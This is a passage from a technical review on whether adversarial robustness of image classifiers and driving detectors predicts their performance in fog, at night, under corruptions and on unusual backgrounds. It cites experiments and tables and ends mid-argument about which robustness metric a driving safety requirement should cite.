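### Gains on small images

The evidence for a positive link comes mostly from CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide. Croce and colleagues measured the accuracy of hardened classifiers from the *RobustBench* leaderboard on three variants of the data set. CIFAR-10-C applies common corruptions to the images, CIFAR-10.1 is a fresh sample of photographs, and CINIC-10 draws its images from another source. Classifiers that were more accurate under pixel attack were also more accurate on all three.

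Clean accuracy might explain this association. Croce and colleagues report no correlation coefficient and don't control for clean accuracy, and they note that gains under attack often come with gains on clean images, as when extra training data raises both. But clean accuracy can't explain all of it, because hardened classifiers, particularly those trained against ℓ2 attacks, tended to beat ordinary ones on CIFAR-10-C despite usually having lower clean accuracy.

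Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, tested directly whether adversarial training improves robustness to common corruptions. They trained a small network, ResNet-18, with and without adversarial training, then tested both versions on 15 types of image corruption at five severities. Earlier studies had mostly used existing adversarially trained models, with perturbation budgets chosen to resist attackers. Kireev and colleagues tried many budgets and kept the one that worked best on corruptions.

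| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 93.3 | 82.7 | 86.5 | 47.7 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 93.6 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 48.4 |

On CIFAR-10 the gain is large, and clean accuracy falls by less than two points. Choosing the budget on the test filters favours the method slightly, but choosing it on four other filters gave the same CIFAR-10 budgets. On ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class of ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels, the best gain was 0.9 points. The network and the filters were the same, so the difference must come from the data. Image size and the number of classes both changed, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

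On CIFAR-10, adversarial training improved accuracy on corrupted images only when the training perturbations were very small. With ℓ∞ training, the best perturbation limit was 1/255. At the usual limit of 8/255, accuracy on corrupted images was 73.8%, slightly lower than with ordinary training. So the CIFAR-10 classifier that was most robust to pixel attacks was not the most accurate on corrupted images.

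Other training methods did better on corruptions. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of ordinary image edits and penalises inconsistent answers, reached 88.6% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 59.3% on ImageNet-100. Adding a form of adversarial training to AugMix raised these figures to 89.6% and 61.1%. Pixel training may therefore be a useful supplement, but a developer who wanted robustness to corruptions would start with another method.

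ImageNet-R, a dataset of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, provides one strong positive case for large images. Taori and colleagues report that a PGD-trained classifier with an altered architecture had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on this dataset and beat the ordinary model by 5.7 points. Renditions usually change an object's texture but keep its outline, so training against pixel perturbations may help a model recognise a van in an unusual paint scheme. The benefit isn't general, because Kireev and colleagues' mildly hardened classifiers scored 33.2% on renditions, the same as their ordinary one.

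Adversarial training also changes a model's confidence, and the stop-sign test based its pass mark on confidence. Expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Kireev and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced this error from 16.6 points to about 10.5. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, however, Croce and colleagues found an average error of 21 points for classifiers hardened against ℓ∞ attacks, compared with 4 for an ordinary classifier. Most of the hardened classifiers were underconfident, and rescaling their confidence values removed much of the error. Without rescaling, a car that acts only when confidence exceeds 0.75 might react late to a sign its model had already identified.

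### Better under noise, worse in fog

The averages reported by Kireev and colleagues combine large gains on some filters with large losses on others. The table shows accuracy on some of the CIFAR-10 filters for ordinary training and for ℓ2 adversarial training at three budgets. A budget of 0.1 gave the best average, and *RobustBench* uses 0.5.

| Filter | Ordinary | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
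| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Glass blur | 56.6 | 77.2 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| Frost | 80.6 | 86.9 | 79.7 | 71.5 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 92.0 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| All 15 filters | 74.6 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

Three noise filters account for about two-thirds of the net gain at the best budget. The average gain over the other twelve filters is 3.7 points. Kireev and colleagues write that adversarial training helped in every category of filter, including weather. But in their detailed results, average accuracy over snow, frost, fog and brightness is 86.3% for the ordinary classifier and 85.8% for the adversarially trained one. Accuracy on fog and contrast fell even at the smallest budget they tried, 0.01.

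The flat boundary used for the certified radius also explains the gains under noise. If the boundary lies at an ℓ2 distance d from the image, noise with standard deviation σ pushes the image across it with probability Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. With σ = 0.1 and d = 0.1, 16% of noisy copies get the wrong answer. If adversarial training moves the boundary out to d = 0.3, this falls to 0.13%. Kireev and colleagues cite a similar argument by Ford and colleagues, who showed that errors under Gaussian noise and nearby adversarial examples are linked.

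The fog formula multiplies the difference in pixel value between an object and its surroundings by t. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can erase any difference of up to 16 grey levels by brightening the darker side of an edge by up to 8 levels and darkening the other side by up to 8. Adversarial training therefore teaches a model not to rely on such faint edges. In the densest simulated fog, t is 0.22 at 25 m, so a car 70 grey levels darker than the road ends up only about 15 levels darker, and its outline becomes one of the faint edges the model learned to ignore. No experiment described here tests this explanation directly, but it fits the results, since performance on fog and low contrast, which both shrink these differences, got steadily worse as the budget grew.

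The size of a filter's change to an image, measured by the ℓ2 norm, poorly predicts how much the filter reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the brightness filter changes an image by 2.3 to 13.0, depending on severity, fog by 2.8 to 10.2, and Gaussian noise by only 2.2 to 5.3. Yet the ordinary classifier got 93.3% of images right after brightness changes and 47.1% after noise.

Kireev and colleagues also tried LPIPS, a distance closer to human judgement that compares how a neural network's internal layers respond to two images. They trained the classifier to withstand changes to those internal responses as well as to the pixels. Accuracy on corrupted images rose a little further, from 83.4% to 84.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 48.4% to 48.8% on ImageNet-100, but accuracy in fog was 76.7%, slightly lower than with plain ℓ2 training.

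### How the list of filters decides the average

Two years earlier, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, concluded that the two kinds of robustness were independent. They trained ResNet-18 to sort ImageNet photographs into birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish. They trained some versions on images altered by attacks, with perturbation budgets chosen at random between about 1/255 and 13/255. Their robustness score is accuracy on altered images divided by accuracy on clean ones, so a score of 1 means no loss of accuracy.

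| Change | Ordinary classifier | PGD-trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Periodic artefacts | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Vertical flip | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Obstruction | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Rotation | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Colour | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Sideways or vertical shift | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Loss of contrast | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Mean | 0.85 | 0.85 |

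Adversarial training clearly raised scores on some of these ten changes and lowered them on others. These effects happened to cancel out, so the equal means don't show that the two kinds of robustness are independent. Noise and blur scores rose while contrast and brightness scores fell, as in the experiments of Kireev and colleagues. Scores fell on most of the changes that resemble a new scene, such as a shift in position or a change of light.

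Much of the disagreement comes from which corruptions each study tests. Laugros and colleagues found that training on one kind of noise protected against other kinds, and that the same held for blur, so they kept one of each. The usual corruption benchmark, which Kireev and colleagues used, has three kinds of noise and four of blur. If Laugros and colleagues had counted noise three times and blur four times, the ordinary classifier would have scored 0.83 and the PGD-trained one 0.88. Counting noise and blur once each cuts the gain that Kireev and colleagues report on CIFAR-10 from 8.8 points to 4.9.

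A developer of driving software should therefore check which filters went into an average before using it. In fog, a camera in good condition produces images with little noise but very low contrast, so an average that gives nearly half its weight to noise and blur is weak evidence of performance in those conditions.

Laugros and colleagues also trained a classifier on all ten changes, which raised its mean score on those changes from 0.85 to 0.97. Against attacks that used full knowledge of the model, it scored between 0.01 and 0.08, about the same as the ordinary classifier. If this carries over to detectors, requiring a minimum score on pixel attacks would rule out a detector that handles fog and glare well but has never trained on attacked images.

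### Why pixel training can increase reliance on backgrounds

Classifiers often use spurious features, which go along with the right answer in the training images but, unlike core features, don't determine it. For example, cows usually stand on grass, so a classifier may learn to look for grass. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, give a mathematical reason why adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features.

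They study a linear model, which predicts a number Y by multiplying each input feature by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker who may change the features by ε can shift the prediction by at most ε·‖θ‖_q, where θ is the list of weights. The norm q depends on the norm of the attack. For an ℓ2 attack, ‖θ‖_q is the ℓ2 norm of the weights. For an ℓ∞ attack it is the sum of their absolute values, for the same reason that the gain from the sign step in PGD was ε·Σ|gᵢ|. The attacker always pushes in the direction of the existing error, so the squared error becomes (|error| + ε·‖θ‖_q)². If the features and the noise follow bell curves, the average is

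L(θ) = (1 − 2/π)·σ² + ( √(2/π)·σ + ε·‖θ‖_q )²

where σ is the standard deviation of the model's ordinary error. Adversarial training minimises this whole expression, so it will accept a somewhat larger ordinary error in return for smaller weights.

As an invented example, suppose the core feature measures a car's outline and gives Y exactly. A second feature measures the tarmac around the car, and in the training images it is an exact copy of the first. Each row of the table divides the weight between the two features differently. The last column gives the standard deviation of the error when the tarmac feature is no longer related to the car, as when a car stands on a grass verge. Both features have a standard deviation of 1.

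| Weight on outline, tarmac | Error in training | ‖θ‖ for an ℓ2 attack | ‖θ‖ for an ℓ∞ attack | Error when the copy fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |

All three rows fit the training images perfectly, so ordinary training gives no basis for choosing between them. Training against ℓ2 attacks favours the middle row, because an attacker must split the budget between two features and does only 71% as much damage as against a model that uses one. But relying on both features makes the model less accurate when the car is not on tarmac.

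Training against ℓ∞ attacks creates no such preference, because the attacker can change both features by the full ε at once. This holds only while the two features have the same scale. If the tarmac feature were three times as large as the outline feature, a weight of one third on it would give the same output, and the ℓ∞ penalty would fall from 1 to 0.33. The best model would then ignore the outline altogether. In a real image, the tarmac feature might be a large, high-contrast area of road behind a faint object.

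Moayeri and colleagues solved the problem numerically with two core and three spurious features that were only partly correlated. As the perturbation budget grew, ℓ2 training moved more weight to the spurious features. ℓ∞ training did so only after they scaled those features up. When they broke the correlations in the test data, a model using all five features was consistently more vulnerable to the change than one using only the core features.

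The theorem covers linear models whose core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input. In a photograph, these features can share pixels, as an object's colour and shape do. Experiments are needed to determine whether real networks behave like the linear model.

### Twenty hardened classifiers on new backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. The set consisted of a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 trained at each of five ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. Adversarial training substantially reduced accuracy on clean images. ResNet-50 fell from 75.8% to 69.1% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 and to 54.5% at 8/255.

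To allow for the loss of clean accuracy, the study divided each classifier's accuracy on altered images by its accuracy on clean ones. This ratio stayed roughly constant across the 20 classifiers for corruption filters, which disturb the object and the background alike. On ObjectNet, where the background, rotation and viewpoint are unusual, the ratio was lower for hardened classifiers.

But a ratio doesn't fully remove the effect of clean accuracy. Suppose the odds of a right answer fall by the same factor on ObjectNet for every ordinary classifier, which is close to the straight-line pattern Taori and colleagues found. If a classifier with 76% clean accuracy scores 36% on ObjectNet, one with 55% will score 18%. The ratio falls from 0.47 to 0.32 without any adversarial training, so some of the decline on ObjectNet may just reflect lower clean accuracy. The correlation of −0.26 that Taori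 and colleagues found on ObjectNet avoids this problem because it uses the fitted line, and it points in the same direction.

Tests with swapped backgrounds are more direct. In ImageNet-9, researchers cut objects out of their photographs and paste them onto backgrounds from other images, either of the same class or of a random class. The gap between a classifier's accuracy on these two versions measures how much it relies on the background. Nine of the ten classifiers trained against ℓ2 attacks had a larger gap than the ordinary classifiers, compared with five of the ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks. For the ResNet-50 trained with the largest ℓ2 budget, random backgrounds reduced accuracy by 18.9% in relative terms, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

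Moayeri and colleagues also used Waterbirds, a set of composite images. In 95% of the training images, land birds appear on land and water birds on water, while the test images mix birds and backgrounds evenly. The researchers retrained only the last layer of each network. All ten classifiers trained against ℓ2 attacks, and six of the ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks, lost more accuracy than the ordinary version when the background didn't match the bird.

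These results matter for driving because a stopped car on a grass verge or a pedestrian on a motorway is an object on the wrong background. They give more reason for concern about ℓ2 training than about ℓ∞ training, which the usual budget of 8/255 refers to. With ℓ∞ attacks, five or six out of ten is close to what chance would give, and in a further set of wider networks ℓ∞ training sometimes reduced reliance on the background. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't explain that reduction.

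Relying on a spurious feature can also raise a classifier's accuracy under pixel attacks. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images so that most from five of the classes were slightly red and most from the other five were slightly green. They trained classifiers on these images without adversarial training and tested them on images with the same tints. Accuracy under attack rose as the tint matched the class more reliably, by up to four times as much as accuracy on unattacked images. A developer could likewise raise a detector's score under attack by training and testing it on roads where the surroundings reveal which objects are present.

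## Evidence from vehicle detectors, segmenters and traffic-sign classifiers

Driving models have to locate objects as well as name them, so results from image classifiers may not hold for them. Researchers have run fewer comparisons on driving models, and nearly all of them compare models that were already trained. These comparisons test the association claim, that models which withstand pixel attacks also do better at night or in bad weather. Their results depend on the attack, the weather and the models chosen. Only one experiment, on traffic signs, compares training methods, which is necessary to test the intervention claim.

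### Seven detectors at night and under attack

The most direct comparison is small and a few years old. In *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on nuScenes, a set of driving recordings from six cameras and a lidar. Each detector draws a three-dimensional box around each object it detects. Four first combine the camera images into a bird's-eye view, a map of the surroundings seen from above, and search that map for objects. The other three do not use such a map and serve as comparisons. Five detectors use only cameras, while TransFusion and BEVFusion add lidar.

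All figures below are mAP on nuScenes, which counts a detection as a hit if its centre is close enough to the true centre on the ground. They aren't comparable with mAP on COCO, which is based on how much the boxes overlap. Zhu and colleagues ran ten rounds of PGD with ℓ∞ budgets from 0.1 to 8 on the 0–255 scale. The PGD columns show results for attacks on the camera images only, and the noise column shows results under Gaussian noise at severity 3 of 5.

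| Detector | Bird's-eye map | Clean | Night | Noise filter | PGD, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | no | 29.8 | 13.9 | 2.7 | 25.4 | 9.3 |
| BEVDet | yes | 29.2 | 12.0 | 3.3 | 17.2 | 3.3 |
| BEVDepth | yes | 33.2 | 13.2 | 4.7 | 21.0 | 3.7 |
| DETR3D | no | 34.7 | 16.0 | 15.7 | 19.5 | 1.8 |
| BEVFormer | yes | 37.0 | 20.1 | 16.5 | 15.7 | 1.6 |
| TransFusion (with lidar) | no | 67.2 | 39.8 | 65.9 | 64.4 | 48.7 |
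| BEVFusion (with lidar) | yes | 68.5 | 43.9 | 63.4 | 62.8 | 30.7 |

BEVFormer and DETR3D have the same backbone, but BEVFormer scores higher on clean images and at night and lower under attack, by 3.8 points at ε = 0.1. At ε = 1 both are close to zero. (Zhu and colleagues' main text gives BEVFormer 6.3 under PGD at ε = 1, but their full results list that score for a single-step attack, under which DETR3D scored 10.4.) BEVFusion and TransFusion show the same reversal, so in both pairs the detector that scores higher under attack does worse at night.

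BEVDepth beats FCOS3D by 3.4 points on clean images, but FCOS3D is slightly better at night and much better under attack. For this pair, the score under attack would have predicted the order at night, unlike the clean score. FCOS3D also beats BEVDet on clean images, at night and under attack. Of the four detectors with a map, two support the association claim when compared with their counterparts and two contradict it.

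Across all seven detectors, the correlation between night scores and scores under PGD at ε = 1, computed from the table, is 0.89. Nearly all of this correlation is due to the two lidar detectors, which score high on both because the attack does not change the lidar data. Among the five camera-only detectors, the correlation is −0.44, or 0.41 after controlling for clean mAP. With only five detectors, the 95% interval around −0.44 runs from about −0.95 to 0.72, so these data are compatible with almost any relationship.

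The night scores also reflect more than darkness. TransFusion's mAP falls from 67.3 by day to 39.8 at night, even though lidar supplies its own light and damaged camera images barely affect the detector (its mAP stayed at or above 65.5 under all 12 filters). The night recordings probably differ in other ways too, such as the mix of objects or their distance. The rain recordings are even less useful as a test. All seven detectors scored slightly higher in rain than in sunshine, so either the rain was too light to matter or the rainy scenes were easier.

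At ε = 8, the five camera-only detectors score between 0.2 and 1.2, too low to rank them. They separate clearly at ε = 0.1, a tenth of a grey level, which is enough to cut BEVFormer's mAP by more than half. But an ordinary 8-bit camera image stores only whole grey levels, so rounding would erase the perturbations that best distinguish these detectors.

Pixel robustness didn't go with robustness to noise either, although hardened classifiers gained most on noise. FCOS3D was the best camera-only detector under PGD and the worst under the noise filter. One possible reason is that FCOS3D's training included random flips but no colour changes, while DETR3D and BEVFormer trained on images with randomly distorted colours. Those two also did far better under the brightness filter, at 33.5 and 35.0 mAP against 15.1 for FCOS3D. Zhu and colleagues found no important training differences within each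 group of similar detectors, but training does differ between groups, which could affect one kind of robustness without affecting the other.

Zhu and colleagues suggest why a bird's-eye map might help a detector under blur and other filters but hurt it under attack. PGD at ε = 1 disturbed the backbone's features about equally in BEVFormer and DETR3D, with normalised errors of 4.80 and 4.75, so the difference must arise later. Their plot of BEVFormer's map under attack showed strong activity in places without objects, which became false alarms. The map covers all the space around the car, including empty road, so it gives an attacker more to corrupt. Under blur and other filters, the map helps by combining evidence from several cameras. They illustrate the activity with a single example, so the explanation is plausible but still needs testing, for instance by removing the map and leaving the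 rest of the detector unchanged.

### Attacks that last for many frames

PGD computes a new perturbation for every frame, whereas darkness and fog change little from one frame to the next. Zhu and colleagues also tested three kinds of attack with adversarial patches, two of which reuse the same patches across frames. In the first, the attacker designs a new patch for each object in each frame. In the second, a single patch for each class, such as cars, is used across the whole data set. In the third, each object keeps its own patches, fixed to its surfaces in three dimensions, throughout a scene. The table gives mAP for patches at the 5% size setting, next to the night scores.

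| Detector | Night | New patch every frame | One patch per class | Same patch through a scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | 20.1 | 4.9 | 19.8 | 18.8 |
| DETR3D | 16.0 | 6.0 | 15.5 | 16.3 |
| FCOS3D | 13.9 | 8.4 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| BEVDepth | 13.2 | 4.3 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| BEVDet | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.8 |

The five detectors rank in the same order under both kinds of lasting patch as they do at night. The order differs when each frame gets a new patch, and it is nearly reversed under PGD at ε = 1. The match between lasting patches and night is one of the few cases where robustness to an attack on pixel values goes with robustness to a change of scene.

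This evidence is still weak. The models rank almost the same on clean images, with only FCOS3D and BEVDepth swapped, so general quality could explain most of the agreement. The two lidar models don't fit the pattern, since TransFusion withstands lasting patches better than BEVFusion but does worse at night. Patches also aren't norm-bounded.

BEVFormer's advantage under lasting patches probably comes partly from combining its current map with maps from earlier frames. Zhu and colleagues rebuilt it without the earlier maps and measured the nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with errors in the accepted boxes. Under patches that last through a scene, BEVFormer scored 35.0 with the earlier maps and 30.3 without them, while DETR3D scored 28.3. The earlier maps therefore account for most of the gap between the two detectors.

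### Segmenters and detectors under synthetic corruptions

Seven detectors are too few for a reliable correlation, and *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* covers many more. It summarises each model by its worst score under 20-round attacks and its worst score under common corruptions at severity 3. It uses 15 corruptions for segmenters and 23 for detectors, eight of which take the depth of the scene into account.

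For segmenters, ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 reduce nearly every score to about the minimum, so only ℓ2 attacks allow a comparison. Under these, the benchmark's main analysis finds a positive but not strong link between robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions. However, the summary of findings describes the link as strong, while the appendix reports no high correlation even under ℓ2 attacks. The main analysis's cautious reading is the safest. The benchmark's team concludes from it that work on one kind of robustness might not improve the other.

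The benchmark lists the ℓ2 budget as 64, which probably means 64/255, or about 0.25, since it lists the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 as 8. Spread evenly over a 512 × 1024 colour image, a perturbation of that size changes each value by about a twentieth of a grey level. As with the detectors on nuScenes, the models differ enough to compare only under perturbations far smaller than the changes weather makes to an image.

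Clean accuracy could account for much of the weak link between the two kinds of robustness. The benchmark reports that clean mIoU correlates strongly with robustness to ℓ2 attacks and somewhat with robustness to corruptions. Its comparison of the two robustness scores doesn't hold clean mIoU constant, so the better segmenters may simply do better on all three measures.

Across the benchmark's 61 detectors, robustness to corruptions was strongly linked to clean mAP but not to robustness to attacks. The second result calls for caution because the corruption scores, like the attack scores, are close to the minimum. The detectors score reasonably well under most filters but fail almost completely under simulated camera motion and depth-based fog, and the summary keeps only the worst result. The team reports that its findings also hold with averages, which helps, though the attack scores remain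 low. The team also lacked the computing power to run every attack on Co-DETR and MM Grounding DINO, the detectors that did best under corruptions, and missing models at the top of one scale can hide a link.

Detectors with transformer backbones did much better under corruptions than most detectors with convolutional backbones, but only marginally better under attack. The TOOD detector did rather well under corruptions. Under attack, it did relatively well with a Swin-B backbone but was among the worst with a ConvNeXt-B backbone. Changing the backbone to improve one score could therefore leave the other unchanged or make it worse.

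These analyses test segmenters on ADE20K, a set of images with 150 object classes, and detectors on COCO. Neither data set is about driving. The benchmark compared its ADE20K results with results on Cityscapes, which contains street scenes. Models that did well on one data set's clean images also did well on the other's, but the agreement was weak for ℓ2 attacks and corruptions. A robustness ranking from general photographs is therefore a poor guide to the ranking on street scenes, even when the test is the same.

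The benchmark also collects published results for hardened segmenters. A UPerNet model with a small ConvNeXt backbone scores 75.2 mIoU on clean images and 34.6 under a combination of attacks with 100 rounds. A useful comparison needs scores this far from zero. But the benchmark has no fog or snow scores for hardened segmenters, so it can't show whether hardening helped or harmed them in those conditions.

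### Synthetic weather and real weather

Most of the weather and noise results above come from filters, which matter for driving only if they predict how models behave in real bad weather. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues tested this for segmenters trained on Cityscapes (*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, 2025). They scored each model on Cityscapes images with 15 filters at severity 3, then on the real fog, rain, snow and night photographs of *ACDC*. The table gives the correlation between the two scores and the square of that correlation, which is the share of the variation in real scores that a straight-line fit to the filter scores accounts for.

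| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 filters | *ACDC* overall | 0.759 | 58% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% |

Mean performance over all filters is a useful guide to which segmenters handle bad conditions better in general. The snow filter alone is an even better guide, although its images don't look much like real snow. The frost filter, which lays a picture of ice crystals over the image, predicts performance in real fog better than the standard fog filter does, perhaps because the fog filter ignores distance. The brightness filter makes images lighter, so it is unsurprisingly a poor guide to performance at night.

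In their benchmark, the same research group concluded that synthetic corruptions are reliable enough to make photographing real bad weather unnecessary. That conclusion is too strong for a vehicle that has to work in fog or after dark. It also concerns only how segmenters rank, not how many points of mIoU one will lose in real snow. Agnihotri and colleagues don't control for clean mIoU either, so part of the agreement may again come from some segmenters being better than others under all conditions.

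The weak result for fog also limits what anyone can infer from pixel scores. Suppose that, across the same models, the pixel score correlates with the filter score at a, and the filter score correlates with the real-weather score at b. The correlation between the pixel score and real weather can then lie anywhere in the range

ab ± √[ (1 − a²)(1 − b²) ]

Here a is the correlation between the pixel score and a filter score, and b is the correlation between the filter score and performance in the real condition. If both are positive, the pixel score is certain to correlate positively with real performance only when a² + b² is greater than 1. For fog, b is 0.349, so if a is 0.5, the correlation between the pixel score and real performance could be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.99, and models that resist pixel attacks could be worse in real fog. To guarantee a positive correlation, a would have to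 be at least 0.94. This threshold is 0.65 for the mean of all filters and 0.50 for snow. In the classifier experiments of Kireev and colleagues, adversarial training reduced accuracy under the fog filter, but that is weak evidence of a loss in real fog if the filter tracks real fog this poorly.

### Searching for the worst colour, shift and blur

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird's Eye View Detection*, searched for the most damaging conditions, whereas filters and recordings test conditions picked in advance. They tested ten camera-only detectors on nuScenes with three kinds of change: shifts in hue, saturation and brightness; stretching and moving the image by up to 10% of its size; and motion blur in a chosen direction. Each of the six cameras has its own settings, so the search covers 18 numbers for colour, 24 for stretching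 and moving, and 12 for blur.

The search doesn't need access to the detector's weights. Because mAP jumps whenever a box crosses the threshold for a hit and stays flat in between, Wang and colleagues use a smoother measure as the target. For each true object, they take the distance to the nearest predicted box of the same class, cap it at the threshold, and add up the results. The search divides the range of each setting into thirds, tries the middle of each part, and divides the most promising parts again, up to 2,500 tries.

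In a comparison on five frames, the detector PETR found an average of 38.4 objects per frame on clean images and about 36 with blur fixed at either end of its range. The most damaging of up to 2,000 random blur settings cut the average to 23.6, and the search cut it to 21.4. Testing only the ends of the range, where a tester might expect the most damage, would therefore have missed the most damaging blur. Random trials produced most of the drop that the search did, as in the pose experiments of Alcorn and colleagues, because in both cases there are only a few numbers to choose.

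The table gives mAP on a small part of nuScenes for five of the models. Wang and colleagues tested BEVFormer with and without its memory of earlier frames, and the table includes the larger version without that memory.

| Detector | Clean | Worst colour | Worst blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| PETR, large version | 38.0 | 18.4 | 9.3 |
| ORA3D | 35.9 | 27.6 | 19.9 |
| BEVFormer, no memory | 31.9 | 18.7 | 18.0 |
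| DETR3D | 31.3 | 22.7 | 16.9 |
| BEVDet | 30.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

PETR had the best clean score of the five but lost three quarters of it under blur. PolarFormer, which uses polar coordinates centred on the car, was the most robust detector overall, although one version of it had a clean score similar to those of PETR and ORA3D. The large benchmark found a strong link between clean performance and robustness to fixed corruptions, but this link seems weaker when a search picks the conditions. One would expect this from the simple model of Miller and colleagues, because its straight-line relationship depends on the shift being in a random direction.

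Zhu and colleagues tested three of the same detectors under PGD. At ε = 1, BEVDet kept a higher mAP than DETR3D and BEVFormer, although it was the only one of the three whose mAP fell to zero under colour changes in the other study. However, all three detectors scored below 4 at ε = 1, and DETR3D scored higher than BEVDet at ε = 0.1. The two studies also used different parts of nuScenes.

BEVDet's results are somewhat suspect because it scored exactly zero on both mAP and the combined nuScenes score under all three kinds of change, while Zhu and colleagues measured 21.1 mAP for it under a fixed brightness filter. Wang and colleagues suggest that the random alterations in BEVDet's training weakened it, but they don't test this. Repeating the experiment with BEVDet retrained without those alterations would show whether the detector or the test caused the zeros.

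The shifted images raise a question about labels. If a camera covers 70° of the scene, moving its image sideways by 10% of the width moves a car 30 m ahead by about 4 m on the ground. A detector that receives no information about the shift cannot put the car in the right place, and the test counts its answer as a miss. Wang and colleagues intend these changes to imitate cameras that differ from the ones used in training, which is a realistic fault, but a failure on this test may call for better camera calibration rather than a more robust detector. Similarly, using separate colour settings for each camera resembles mismatched sensors more than dusk, which would darken all six images together.

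In a larger test on 150 scenes, Wang and colleagues searched for harmful settings on only the first and 21st frames of each scene and reused them on the frames that followed. BEVFormer with memory fell from 37.0 mAP to 26.7 under colour changes and to 18.1 under stretching and moving. With five random settings tried on every frame, it scored 30.7 and 25.8 respectively. BEVFormer without memory started at 13.2 and fell below 1 under every kind of change. Memory seems to help against lasting changes, as it did against lasting patches, though in the smaller test it slightly lowered the robustness of the larger BEVFormer.

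### Training on snow instead of pixel noise

Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues used adversarial training on their detectors, and the segmentation benchmark tested its adversarially trained models only under attack. These studies therefore can't show how adversarial training affects a driving model in bad weather. The closest evidence comes from small traffic-sign classifiers.

*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) starts from the formula for adversarial training and replaces the pixel perturbation. Where PGD training uses x + δ, with δ limited by a norm, the new method uses G(x, δ), a learned program that takes a clear image and returns the same image with some amount of snow, haze or another natural change. The setting δ now describes the change in the weather:

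minimise over θ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in Δ of L(f_θ(G(x, δ)), y) ]

The two methods have nearly the same training formula but prepare a classifier for quite different images. The fog formula can stand in for G as an example. Suppose δ is the fog density, between 0 and 0.06 per metre, and the image shows the dark car from the earlier example, 25 m away with a pixel value of 40 in fog of brightness 200. Training with G can then show the classifier the car at any value from 40 to about 164, with all pixels at the same distance changing together. PGD training at 8/255 shows it the car at values between 32 and 48, and each pixel can change independently.

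The experiment used CURE-TSR, a data set of traffic-sign images with several kinds of bad conditions, each graded from level 0 (unaltered) to level 5 (worst). For each kind of condition, it compared three ways of training.

1. Ordinary training on labelled images from levels 0 and 2.
2. Adversarial training with PGD on the same labelled images.
3. Training with G. The program first learned to turn level 0 images into level 2 images, without using the labels at level 2. The classifier then trained on labelled images from level 0 only, altered by G.

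All the classifiers were then tested on levels 3 to 5, which are harsher than anything in training. The classifiers trained with G were more accurate than both others in every case, even though the comparison favoured the other two, which had labelled examples of the bad conditions. This is fairly direct evidence that training time is better spent preparing for the weather itself than for pixel attacks.

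It agrees with the classifier experiments, where AugMix beat adversarial training on corrupted images. Robey (2024) later included the work as a chapter of *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, in the part on changes in the data. He covered pixel perturbations in a separate part, treating the two as problems that need different methods.

The method requires somebody to decide which conditions matter and collect images of each, because G learns only the change it has examples of. Pixel attacks don't require this, which is part of their appeal to developers who can't foresee every kind of weather. The test also used a classifier trained on mild snow and showed it heavier snow, so it doesn't show how that classifier would do in fog or with a low sun behind the sign.

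Classifying signs is also easier than detecting them, because the classifier receives an image already centred on the sign and only has to choose a class. A detector has to find the sign first, when it may cover only a few pixels, and then keep finding it as the car approaches. The studies above provide the methods and data for repeating the experiment with a detector, including strong attacks, searches for bad conditions and real photographs from *ACDC*, but none of them combines these on a hardened driving model.

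## Which robustness metric a driving requirement should cite

Without a direct test on a hardened driving detector, anyone writing a safety requirement today has to choose a metric on incomplete evidence. There is a case against citing a pixel-norm score in a requirement about weather or pose.

1. A safety requirement addresses a named hazard, such as missing a pedestrian at dusk.
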